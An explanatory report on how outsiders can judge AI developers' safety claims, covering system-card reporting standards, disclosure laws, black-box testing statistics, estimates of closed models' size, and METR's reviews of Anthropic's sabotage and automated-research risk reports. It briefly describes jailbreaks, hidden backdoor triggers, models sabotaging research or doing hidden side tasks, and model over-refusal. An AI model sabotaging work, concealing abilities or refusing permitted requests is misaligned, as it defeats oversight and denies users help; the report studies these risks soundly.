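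A model that grades answers can be biased. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such graders recognised answers from their own model family and marked them more generously. Companies should report a model's best score alongside its average, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. In one example invented by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47 percent across its runs and scores 69 percent in its best run.

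The last group of criteria concerns judgment, and developers may find it the most awkward. They have to forecast how much users will improve the model's performance over the next three to six months, or over one to two years if the weights are public. They also have to state how much time the safety team had to consider the results. McCaslin and colleagues cite news reports that, for some past releases, this was only days or hours.

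*Evaluation Cards*, which covers 5,816 models, gives some idea of how common such gaps are in AI benchmark results generally. It found that 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, though some of the missing settings may be recorded elsewhere. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold in about half of the cases.

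### Common omissions

Several omissions make a model look safer than the evidence warrants.

Some developers publish results only for the model with its safeguards on, and those results may no longer hold once users find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Testing only without safeguards can also understate what a model can do. In two biological and chemical tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, perhaps because the training that stopped the model from refusing requests also damaged its skills. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting results for both versions.

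Comparisons with people are often vague. A claim that a model scores "above human average" means little if the document doesn't say whether the humans were students, general biologists or specialists in the technique being tested. A weak baseline can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because people who are tired, badly paid or short of time score low.

When a developer has tested only an earlier version of the model, which is often less capable, STREAM gives full credit only if the card includes an estimate of the difference. Developers sometimes also change the test. For its o3 model, OpenAI rewrote a multiple-choice benchmark of laboratory protocols as open-ended questions. This probably made it a better test, but nobody can compare the results with published ones unless the changes are documented.

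STREAM does little to address tests that developers leave out of their reports, because a grader applies most of it to each reported test in turn. A developer with five well-documented tests and five poorly documented ones could improve its marks by omitting the latter. A good STREAM grade therefore doesn't guarantee that the list of tests is complete.

System cards tend to accompany a public release, but a company's staff may have been using the model for some time before then. They may have given it access to the company's code and computers, which customers never get. None of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index directly covers what an unreleased model may do inside the company. Seven of the 13 companies did disclose the stages of a release, which can include internal testing, but a list of stages doesn't show what the model did during them or who monitored it.

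Filling all these gaps would not show that a model is safe. STREAM grades only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can comply fully while running badly flawed tests. The developer in the example could describe its 50 questions perfectly and earn all 20 points, even if the questions covered textbook facts that no attacker needs. Busy officials or journalists may well mistake that score for a safety rating. Companies might also put effort into writing up tests instead of improving them. Full reporting can still be defended because it lets a competent reader see that the questions are too easy, but this only works if such readers exist and somebody listens to them.

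### Evidence that a company followed its safety framework

A safety framework describes what a company planned to do on the day of publication, and the company can usually revise it. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had disclosed thresholds at which they would treat a risk as unacceptable or add safeguards. These disclosures are useful, but they are not evidence that any company acted on its thresholds.

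Companies' earlier promises give some reason for caution. Wan and colleagues cite a study of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration, including one to protect model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that signed had published nothing about how they were doing this. They may have been protecting the weights without saying so. When the index team asked about it the following year, some companies disclosed measures for the first time, and 8 of the 13 companies scored earned the point for disclosure.

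Suppose the invented developer's framework promises to test every new model for pathogen knowledge before release, and to add stricter safeguards at a score of 50 percent. If the system card then contains the sentence "we followed our framework", the developer has only repeated its promise. Some things would be better evidence:

- A dated copy of the framework, ideally lodged with an outside body, showing that the developer fixed the 50 percent line before it ran the test.
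- A result for each promised test, on the version that customers got, from before the release date.
- A decision that cost the company something. If the model scored 52 percent and came out two months late with new safeguards, the framework probably changed what the company did.
- Confirmation from someone outside the company who has seen the records.

The third is the most persuasive of those an ordinary reader can find, but it is available only when a model crosses a threshold. A developer whose models always score a little below the threshold may have safe models, or it may adjust its tests and thresholds until the models pass. Its published documents would look much the same in either case. A reader can tell the two apart by comparing successive versions of the framework and checking whether the threshold moved, or the test got easier, shortly before a release.

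### The developers' reasons

Companies increasingly explain why they withhold information instead of leaving answers blank. In 2025, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by saying that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged 33 omissions.

Google acknowledged 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them. It said that people who knew where it gets its training data could plant harmful material there. It would not report environmental effects because, it said, the industry has no standard way to measure them. It also argued that rivals or attackers could use the total amount of computing power, combined with a model's size, design and training data, to work out how Google builds its models.

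That last argument is reasonable. IBM and Writer disclosed their computing power, but this doesn't refute the argument, since rivals may have less to learn from them. But the argument doesn't apply to the details of safety tests, such as the qualifications of the human experts. The companies themselves seem to accept that some disclosure about security is harmless, since Anthropic and Google both described their measures against theft of the weights in enough detail to earn the point.

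Legal risk probably explains more of these omissions than companies admit. Several developers face copyright suits over their training data, and anything they publish about it could help the plaintiffs. Preparing a report also takes time, and one company told the index team that it was too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

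Under STREAM, a developer can black out dangerous details in a sample question, or leave out its methods for defeating safeguards, and still get credit. To do so, it must show the missing material to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the system card. The public then has to trust the outside party instead of relying on the company alone.

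### What the law requires companies to publish

Until recently nearly all of this was voluntary. Three sets of rules now bear on it, though one has yet to take effect.

| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, whose duties for these models began in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
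| For the public | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce severe risks | The safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | The safety framework |
| For regulators | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
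| What companies may withhold from the public | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Redactions allowed |

The EU's AI Act itself requires very little publication. The main thing developers of general-purpose models must publish is a summary of their training data, whether or not they have signed the code. Companies disclose less about training data than about any other subject, and Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to raise scores. Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders of the index, also helped to write the code. As of December 2025, seven of the 13 companies had signed the code in full and xAI had signed in part. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed.

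SB 53 is more useful to outside readers. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. A materially false statement about compliance can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's claim that it followed its framework somewhat more credible than before, although $1 million is a small sum for a company of that size.

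California's rules on redaction are also stricter than ordinary practice. A developer that removes something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell whether the company cut a passage or never covered the subject, which they can seldom do from a system card alone. But the law doesn't require STREAM's level of detail, so a summary of a risk assessment could comply without giving the number of questions or the margin of error.

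The public learns least about how companies use their own models internally. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it manages the risks of this use. The developer must also send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but these are exempt from the state's public records law. Reports of particular incidents are exempt too, though the office must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the state will have its own oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. Researchers who want to know what a company's unreleased models are doing will still depend mostly on what the company chooses to disclose.

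## How much can be learned by querying a system from outside?

Once a model is on sale, a researcher can ask it her own questions and judge the answers, so she no longer has to rely on the company's account of it. How much she learns depends heavily on whether the model succeeds or fails.

### Why outside tests give lower bounds

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, provided the tester has ruled out luck (guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right) and copying (the answer may have been in its training data). A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model may have the skill but have refused, misread a clumsy prompt, needed a second attempt or lacked a tool that a determined user would supply.

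Outside tests give a lower bound on what a model can do. A more skilful tester may later raise that bound, and it still holds if a less skilful tester finds nothing.

Models' scores on factual questions can differ widely even when their knowledge is probably the same. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on obscure facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 17 percentage points higher when it could reason before answering, although the average gain across 30 models was only about 2 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 percent, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73 percent. On one of the harder sets of questions, Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85 percent of the time and 3.7 Sonnet 15 percent. Li thinks it plausible that Sonnet 4 still knows the answers but accepts that the scores can't prove it.

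Testers can prove that a system is capable of giving a dangerous answer by getting one, but they can't rule it out even with a thousand harmless answers. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. With some assumptions, though, testers can use a run of harmless answers to estimate how often dangerous ones occur.

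### The rule of three

A tester sends a chatbot 300 requests and gets no dangerous answer. Call the true rate of dangerous answers p, and assume that the requests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the next. The chance that a single answer is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row are harmless is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, the tester rejects any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value she can't reject is the one for which

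(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a tester runs 300 trials on a chatbot and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, at about three divided by the number of clean trials. If people use the chatbot a million times a day, it could still give up to 10,000 dangerous answers a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about three million clean trials. A single dangerous answer among the 300 would raise the limit on the rate to about 1.6 percent.

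Statisticians say such a limit holds at 95 percent confidence, meaning that if the true rate were 1 percent or more, a test this clean would happen at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 1 percent.

The bound also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 questions and sends ten versions of each. If the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, she learns only as much from those 300 requests as she would from 30 trials, and the correct bound is nearer 10 percent.

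A more serious difficulty is that the trials must resemble real use, and outsiders rarely know what real use looks like because companies disclose little about who uses their models and for what. For example, a tester might write only in English, while 5 percent of real requests are in languages where the safeguards work badly. If one in five of those requests gets a dangerous answer, the overall rate is 1 percent, or 10,000 out of a million requests a day. The tester could send three million English requests without getting any of these dangerous answers.

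Even a perfect sample of ordinary use would not show what an attacker can do, because an attacker searches for one wording that works and reuses it, rather than choosing requests at random. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test questions miss, such as jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). If a backdoor responds only to a particular ten-word phrase, it will almost never cause a failure in normal use, and no random sample of a practical size will find it.

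### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why querying an AI system from outside isn't enough to audit it rigorously. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from their inputs and outputs, found these reasons unconvincing and answered them one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

| Casper and colleagues' objection | O'Neil's reply |
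|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter | Her audits don't guess. They use all the records she can get of how a system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study parts of the system separately, such as its filters | True, but an audit should find out whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, for example when a system passes tests for discrimination although its reasoning is biased | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system passes a good set of tests consistently |
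| Methods for explaining a black box's decisions are unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. Auditors should test for harm |
| The results give little help in fixing a problem | True, but fixing it is somebody else's job, and an auditor paid to make repairs would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil concedes most of the factual points but disagrees about what an audit is for, and she seems to be right on the questions she works on. If a regulator wants to know whether a hospital's software gave Black patients less care than equally ill white patients, it can find out by comparing what happened to the two groups, and reading the code would add little. Her method also avoids the sampling problem because the records come from real use.

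But O'Neil gets her records of real cases and outcomes from companies that cooperate or from regulators that can require them. Those records are information about how people used the system, so by this report's definitions her audits combine black-box with outside-the-box access. A researcher with an ordinary customer account has no comparable records. O'Neil has a good argument that auditors can work without access to a system's internals, but it doesn't show that they can work without the owner's help.

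Records of the past are also no use for events that haven't happened yet. Casper and colleagues have the better case on questions about rare or future behaviour, such as whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or contains a backdoor. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a harmful answer, while an outsider mostly has to search by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seems absent is only dormant.

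Outsiders can get some of the benefits of access to a model's weights by working with a different model whose weights are public. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones. This method helps outsiders find failures, but finding none gives no assurance that the closed model has none.

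Each side is partly right about biased reasoning. A lender that treats applicants fairly in every test and every real case has not harmed anyone, whatever its software computes. But a developer who knows the tests in advance could adjust the system to pass them, a risk that Casper and colleagues raise. Using real records or new questions instead of a widely known benchmark removes most of that risk.

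Companies also have a stake in the outcome of this argument. While lobbying the European Union on its AI law in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Which model is answering?

Anyone who tests a model over the internet is trusting the provider to run the model it advertises. Many companies rent out access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and they don't always tell customers when they have changed a model. A company can cut its costs by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision. It can also train the model further or add a hidden watermark to its text.

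*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer could check whether a service is running a model's published weights unaltered. She sends the service a set of prompts several times each, then runs the same prompts through the published weights on a computer she controls. A statistical test measures how much the two sets of answers differ and checks whether chance could explain the difference. With about 10 answers per prompt, the best-performing simple version of the test detected a typical alteration about 77 percent of the time.

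In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran this test on 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. A researcher who measured one of these altered versions was not measuring the model Meta had released, though they were not necessarily worse or less safe. The other 20 services may also have altered their models, since the test misses some alterations.

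The comparison needs a trustworthy copy of the original, and for a closed model, only the company has one. An outsider can save today's answers and compare them with next month's, which may reveal that something has changed. She can't tell from this whether either version is the one the system card describes.

Shared mistakes can suggest whether two models are related. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56 percent of the time, which suggests that they share weights. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, successive versions gave the same wrong answer less than 10 percent of the time, which is consistent with OpenAI retraining the model each time. The comparisons between successive versions often rest on a few dozen questions or fewer, and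 no outsider can confirm them. The method also shows only whether models are related, and two services could run closely related models with very different safeguards.

### Estimating the size of a closed model

A model's size is its number of parameters, in practice the number of its weights. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, GPT-4 was the first model whose size OpenAI did not disclose. Researchers have since tried to infer the sizes of closed models from what customers can observe.

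Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its speed and price. A larger model tends to be slower and more expensive for each word it produces, because the computer has to read more parameters. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, from the research group Epoch AI, calculates how fast and cheaply a company could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4, and compares the results with the speed and price of OpenAI's later GPT-4o. It concludes that GPT-4o had about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, or roughly 200 billion. This estimate depends on guesses about OpenAI's hardware and profit margin, and on the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI never published either.

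Li's method relies on facts a model has memorized. Unlike the answer to a sum, the year a minor bridge opened can't be worked out, so a model must have stored it, and each parameter can store only a limited amount. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, removed 89 that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong, and measured what share of the rest each open-weight model answered correctly. Larger models scored higher, in a regular enough pattern to estimate a model's unknown size from its score.

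*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also measures memory, but uses texts that practically every model has seen. Nikolić cut fragments of 4 to 24 tokens (words or parts of words) from 37 such texts, including the Bible, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asked each model for the next word. Larger models are better at this. One version of the method estimates a model's size from its pattern of scores. Another compares the closed model with open ones and reports the largest open model that the closed one clearly beats.

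Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each word. This makes their size harder to estimate than that of dense models, which use all of them. For mixtures of experts, Nikolić claims only a minimum size. He reports either half the estimate from the scores or the size of the largest open model that the system outscored, whichever is higher.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method for inferring a language model's width, or hidden dimension, from its scores for possible next words. The width is the length of the list of internal numbers that the model uses to calculate a score for every entry in its vocabulary. This list is much shorter than the vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries, so the scores vary together in patterns. A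 mathematical analysis of enough scores can reveal the width.

Providers once gave customers tools that made it fairly cheap to find a model's width. Most have withdrawn them, and some now show only the probability of the word the model chose. NightVision gets around this restriction by sending strange mixtures of scripts, emoji and Braille, which make the next word very unpredictable, and by repeating each prompt up to a million times until many of the same words have appeared in reply to different prompts. It then measures how long the service takes to respond to inputs of different lengths. This delay depends on the width and the number of layers, so a researcher who knows the width can estimate the number of layers. The two figures can then be used to estimate the number of parameters.

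| Method | What it measures | Models used for calibration | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for GPT-4o | Speed and price | Hypothetical smaller versions of GPT-4 | Could easily be off by a factor of 2 |
| Li, revised version | Recall of obscure facts | 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters | 90 percent interval of about 3.2 times in either direction |
| Nikolić | Next-word accuracy on famous texts | 19 dense open models, from 8 to 405 billion | All within a factor of 2 when left out of the calibration; only a minimum for mixtures of experts |
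| Ellis and colleagues | Probability of the chosen word, and response time | 32 open models, from 135 million to 30 billion | Mean error of about 53 percent for models of at least 3 billion when the width is accurate; about 65 percent when NightVision estimates the width too |

The errors in the last column aren't directly comparable. A mean error of 53 percent doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and percentage error can't exceed 100 percent for an underestimate but has no limit for an overestimate.

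NightVision also needs about 400 billion tokens for a typical target, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues did not test it on closed commercial services, where the hardware is unknown and other customers' requests may affect the delay.

### One estimate, worked through

On Li's fitted line, a model with one trillion parameters scores about 71.9 percent, and each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, which is 10.7 points more than the trillion-parameter model. Dividing 10.7 by 15.9 gives about 0.67 of a tenfold increase:

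size ≈ 1 trillion × 10<sup>0.67</sup> ≈ 4.7 trillion parameters

Dividing and multiplying the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 by 3.2 gives a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Quoting only "4.7 trillion" makes the estimate seem much more certain than the evidence supports.

Even this interval is probably too narrow. The largest open model in the calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 extrapolates well beyond the data. Li warns that estimates above a trillion parameters are less certain than the interval implies.

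The size estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the score. A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to only 8 points, so if anything other than size raises or lowers a closed model's score by that much, the estimate moves to the edge of the interval.

### Do closed models behave like open ones?

All of these methods except Epoch AI's assume that a closed model follows the same pattern as the open models used for calibration. Nobody can check this directly, because companies keep the sizes of their closed models secret. Some indirect tests exist, with mixed results.

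Refusals are a clear problem for these estimates. By Li's line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73 percent implies about 1.1 trillion parameters, while Sonnet 4's score of 51 percent implies about 49 billion. Sonnet 4 probably scored lower because it declined to answer some questions, not because Anthropic shrank the model to less than a twentieth of its size. Nikolić's results support this, since he puts Sonnet 4 at no less than 405 billion parameters, far above even the top of Li's interval, about 160 billion.

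Li describes the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. But the calibration makes the problem worse, because Li left out open models that refused excessively or that later training had damaged. The reported 3.2-fold error therefore applies to models that answer fairly readily. Even among those, the method estimated one 70-billion-parameter model at about 490 billion parameters and one 109-billion-parameter model at about 18 billion.

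The scoring rule can affect an estimate of a model's size as much as the model itself does. The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely on social media. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis using Li's released code. That first version deducted marks for wrong answers. According to Li's paper, a model's score on a set of questions could fall below zero, but the code stopped it at zero, which raised the scores of small models that guessed a lot. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They claim only that the method was too sensitive to such choices, not that 1.5 trillion is right.

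Li replied with results from different settings, in which the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The 4.7 trillion figure comes from the later revision, which no longer deducts for wrong answers and reports ranges.

This exchange shows why a good fit to open models is not enough. Li had chosen the settings that fitted the open models best. But in the list of results, one setting explained 91 percent of the variation among open models and gave an estimate of 7.6 trillion for GPT-5.5, while another explained 88 percent and gave 3.1 trillion. The small difference in fit gives a researcher little basis for choosing between them, yet the second estimate is less than half the first.

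Nikolić's minimum sizes have held up better so far. He tested them on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and none exceeded the true size, though they were sometimes very loose. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the minimum was only 111 billion. In one other case the minimum was correct only because the method halves its estimate, which was 302 billion for a model of 176 billion. A closed model trained unusually heavily on classic books could still look larger than it is.

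GPT-4o is a more encouraging case, because three methods can be compared on it. Epoch AI estimates 200 billion parameters, within a factor of 2, or 100 to 400 billion. Nikolić's minimum is 111 billion. GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent on Li's questions, which corresponds to about 390 billion on the revised line, with an interval from 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. A size between 120 and 400 billion would fit all three. This agreement is some evidence for that range, because Epoch AI's method depends on hardware costs and the other two on what the model has memorized, so they are unlikely to share the same error. All three are still estimates, though, and could prove wrong if OpenAI published the model's size.

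### Estimating training compute

Laws and company policies often refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. For a dense model, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Anyone can make this estimate when a developer publishes both numbers. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* calculates 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the Chinese model GLM-4 this way and labels the estimate high-precision.

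For most closed models, at least one of the two numbers is missing. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations from OpenAI's hardware and the length of the training run, and labelled the estimate low-precision. An estimate for one model can then affect the estimate for another. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead, because Inflection's previous model had used that much and the new one performed better. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that a better model took at least as much compute, which need not be true.

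Putting Li's estimates of size into the formula gives the wrong answer for a mixture of experts. The number of training operations depends on the parameters that the model uses for each word, while Li found that factual recall depends more on the total number of parameters. The amount of training text would also be unknown.

These errors matter most near a legal threshold, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's SB 53. If an outsider estimates a model's compute at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure is between about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so she can't tell whether the model is above the threshold.

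### Size and danger

A model's parameter count is a good guide to how many obscure facts it has stored, but not to how well it reasons. Li compared open models released between 2023 and 2026 and found that, at a given size, newer ones recalled no more facts than older ones. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. At that rate, a model could score about 24 points higher than one of the same size released a year earlier, and a researcher who knew only their sizes would not expect the difference.

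The same applies to versions of one model. OpenAI's Pro versions spend longer reasoning about each request than the ordinary versions, but Li found that in three of four cases they scored only about 1 percentage point higher on recall. Measuring size this way makes the two versions look almost identical, although a user would notice the difference on a difficult problem.

Newer or better models are not always larger. OpenAI released GPT-4o a year after GPT-4, but if Epoch AI is right, GPT-4o had about an eighth as many parameters. The Decoder reports that companies had learned to train smaller models on more data.

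A model's size affects who could run it if somebody stole the weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with 4.7 trillion parameters takes up 4.7 terabytes, and even a model at the low end of Li's interval would need 1.5 terabytes of memory to run at full speed. No laptop has that much memory, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could get it. A small model with the same dangerous abilities would be more worrying if stolen, because far more people could run it.

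## What do reviewers who see confidential evidence add?

An outsider with only a system card and a customer account has to guess how much the developer left out. A few reviewers can compare the full version of a safety report with the public one because a company has shown them both. One is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do on their own. It has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and published what it could about the differences between the two versions.

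### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, would sabotage something important, such as safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the same risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, including AI research, and so help cause a catastrophe.

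| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw beyond the public text | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, test data, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | An internal review, some results of internal monitoring, the questions in a staff survey |
| Marked redactions | Short passages on data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Five passages | None |
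| METR's view of them | Justified | Appropriate, though Anthropic could have published part of one | METR did not review what Anthropic had left out |
| Effect of the hidden material | Supported extending the conclusion to Opus 4.1 | Little | Made the risk look lower, but not by enough |
| METR's verdict | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed, but found some supporting claims weak | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

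The marked redactions were mostly harmless. In 2025, the only ones that mattered to METR's assessment were an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed these to agree that findings about one model applied to the other. The public report mentions, at METR's suggestion, that Anthropic shared this information. Readers therefore know that a hidden figure supports the claim, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR could not verify the figure.

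In March 2026, Anthropic gave a reason for each of the five cuts. It labelled four "intellectual property protection", though METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought publishing any of the five passages in full would have disadvantaged Anthropic while adding little to the public's understanding of the risk.

Information that Anthropic had simply left out of the report mattered more. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those. This and other details led METR to downgrade a "significant" objection to a "minor" one. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and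 that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR then worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about undetected errors in other experiments.

The public report does not mark where it omits details that Anthropic disclosed in correspondence, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a company has withheld. METR judged the marked redactions reasonable, but it did not examine whether Anthropic should have published those other details.

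Reviewers can also improve a report before the public sees it. After METR commented on Anthropic's February 2026 draft about Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised it, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The final review is therefore a poor record of the original draft. In a note on the two versions, METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the original.

### A true conclusion with weak support

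The May 2026 review is the most instructive, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

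Three people answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and four of them changed their answers. The fifth never answered the question directly, but the report still stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR repeated the mistake in its March review, writing that all five had changed their minds. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic gave it more details for the May review.

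The survey had other weaknesses. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 49 percent would have ticked the same box. The form staff filled in included a statement that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which may have put pressure on them, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Because of its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

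Anthropic set out to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without doing all of it, for instance if models wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) writes that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped persuade it but was not enough. METR also relied on its own test results and on something anyone could have observed, that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research.

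A conclusion can be true even if the evidence for it is weak. One way to judge the evidence is to ask whether it would have looked different if the conclusion had been false. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and thinks the survey would come out clean for 95 percent of safe models and 70 percent of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, a clean survey lowers the chance of danger only to about 8 percent. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of going several months in public use without anybody reporting what it can do, and that a safe model is certain to go that long without such a report. Several months without a report then lower the chance of danger from about 8 percent to below 1 percent.

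These numbers are invented, but they show why METR could be confident in May about a claim that the report had not established. The evidence behind that confidence arrived after Anthropic had released the model, so it can't justify the decision to release it. There would be no such evidence for a model that only the company's own staff use.

METR separately rates the quality of the reasoning behind each of a report's main claims, the adequacy of the information, and its own agreement with the claim. A news story that included only the line "outside experts agree the risk is very low" would report the agreement rating accurately but omit the other two.

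### When the hidden version mattered

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, is a clearer case of the public text giving a different impression from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the two versions said about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions could be accurate, but a reader of the public one would probably have thought the speedup was further below 2.

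METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report and studied extensive internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.

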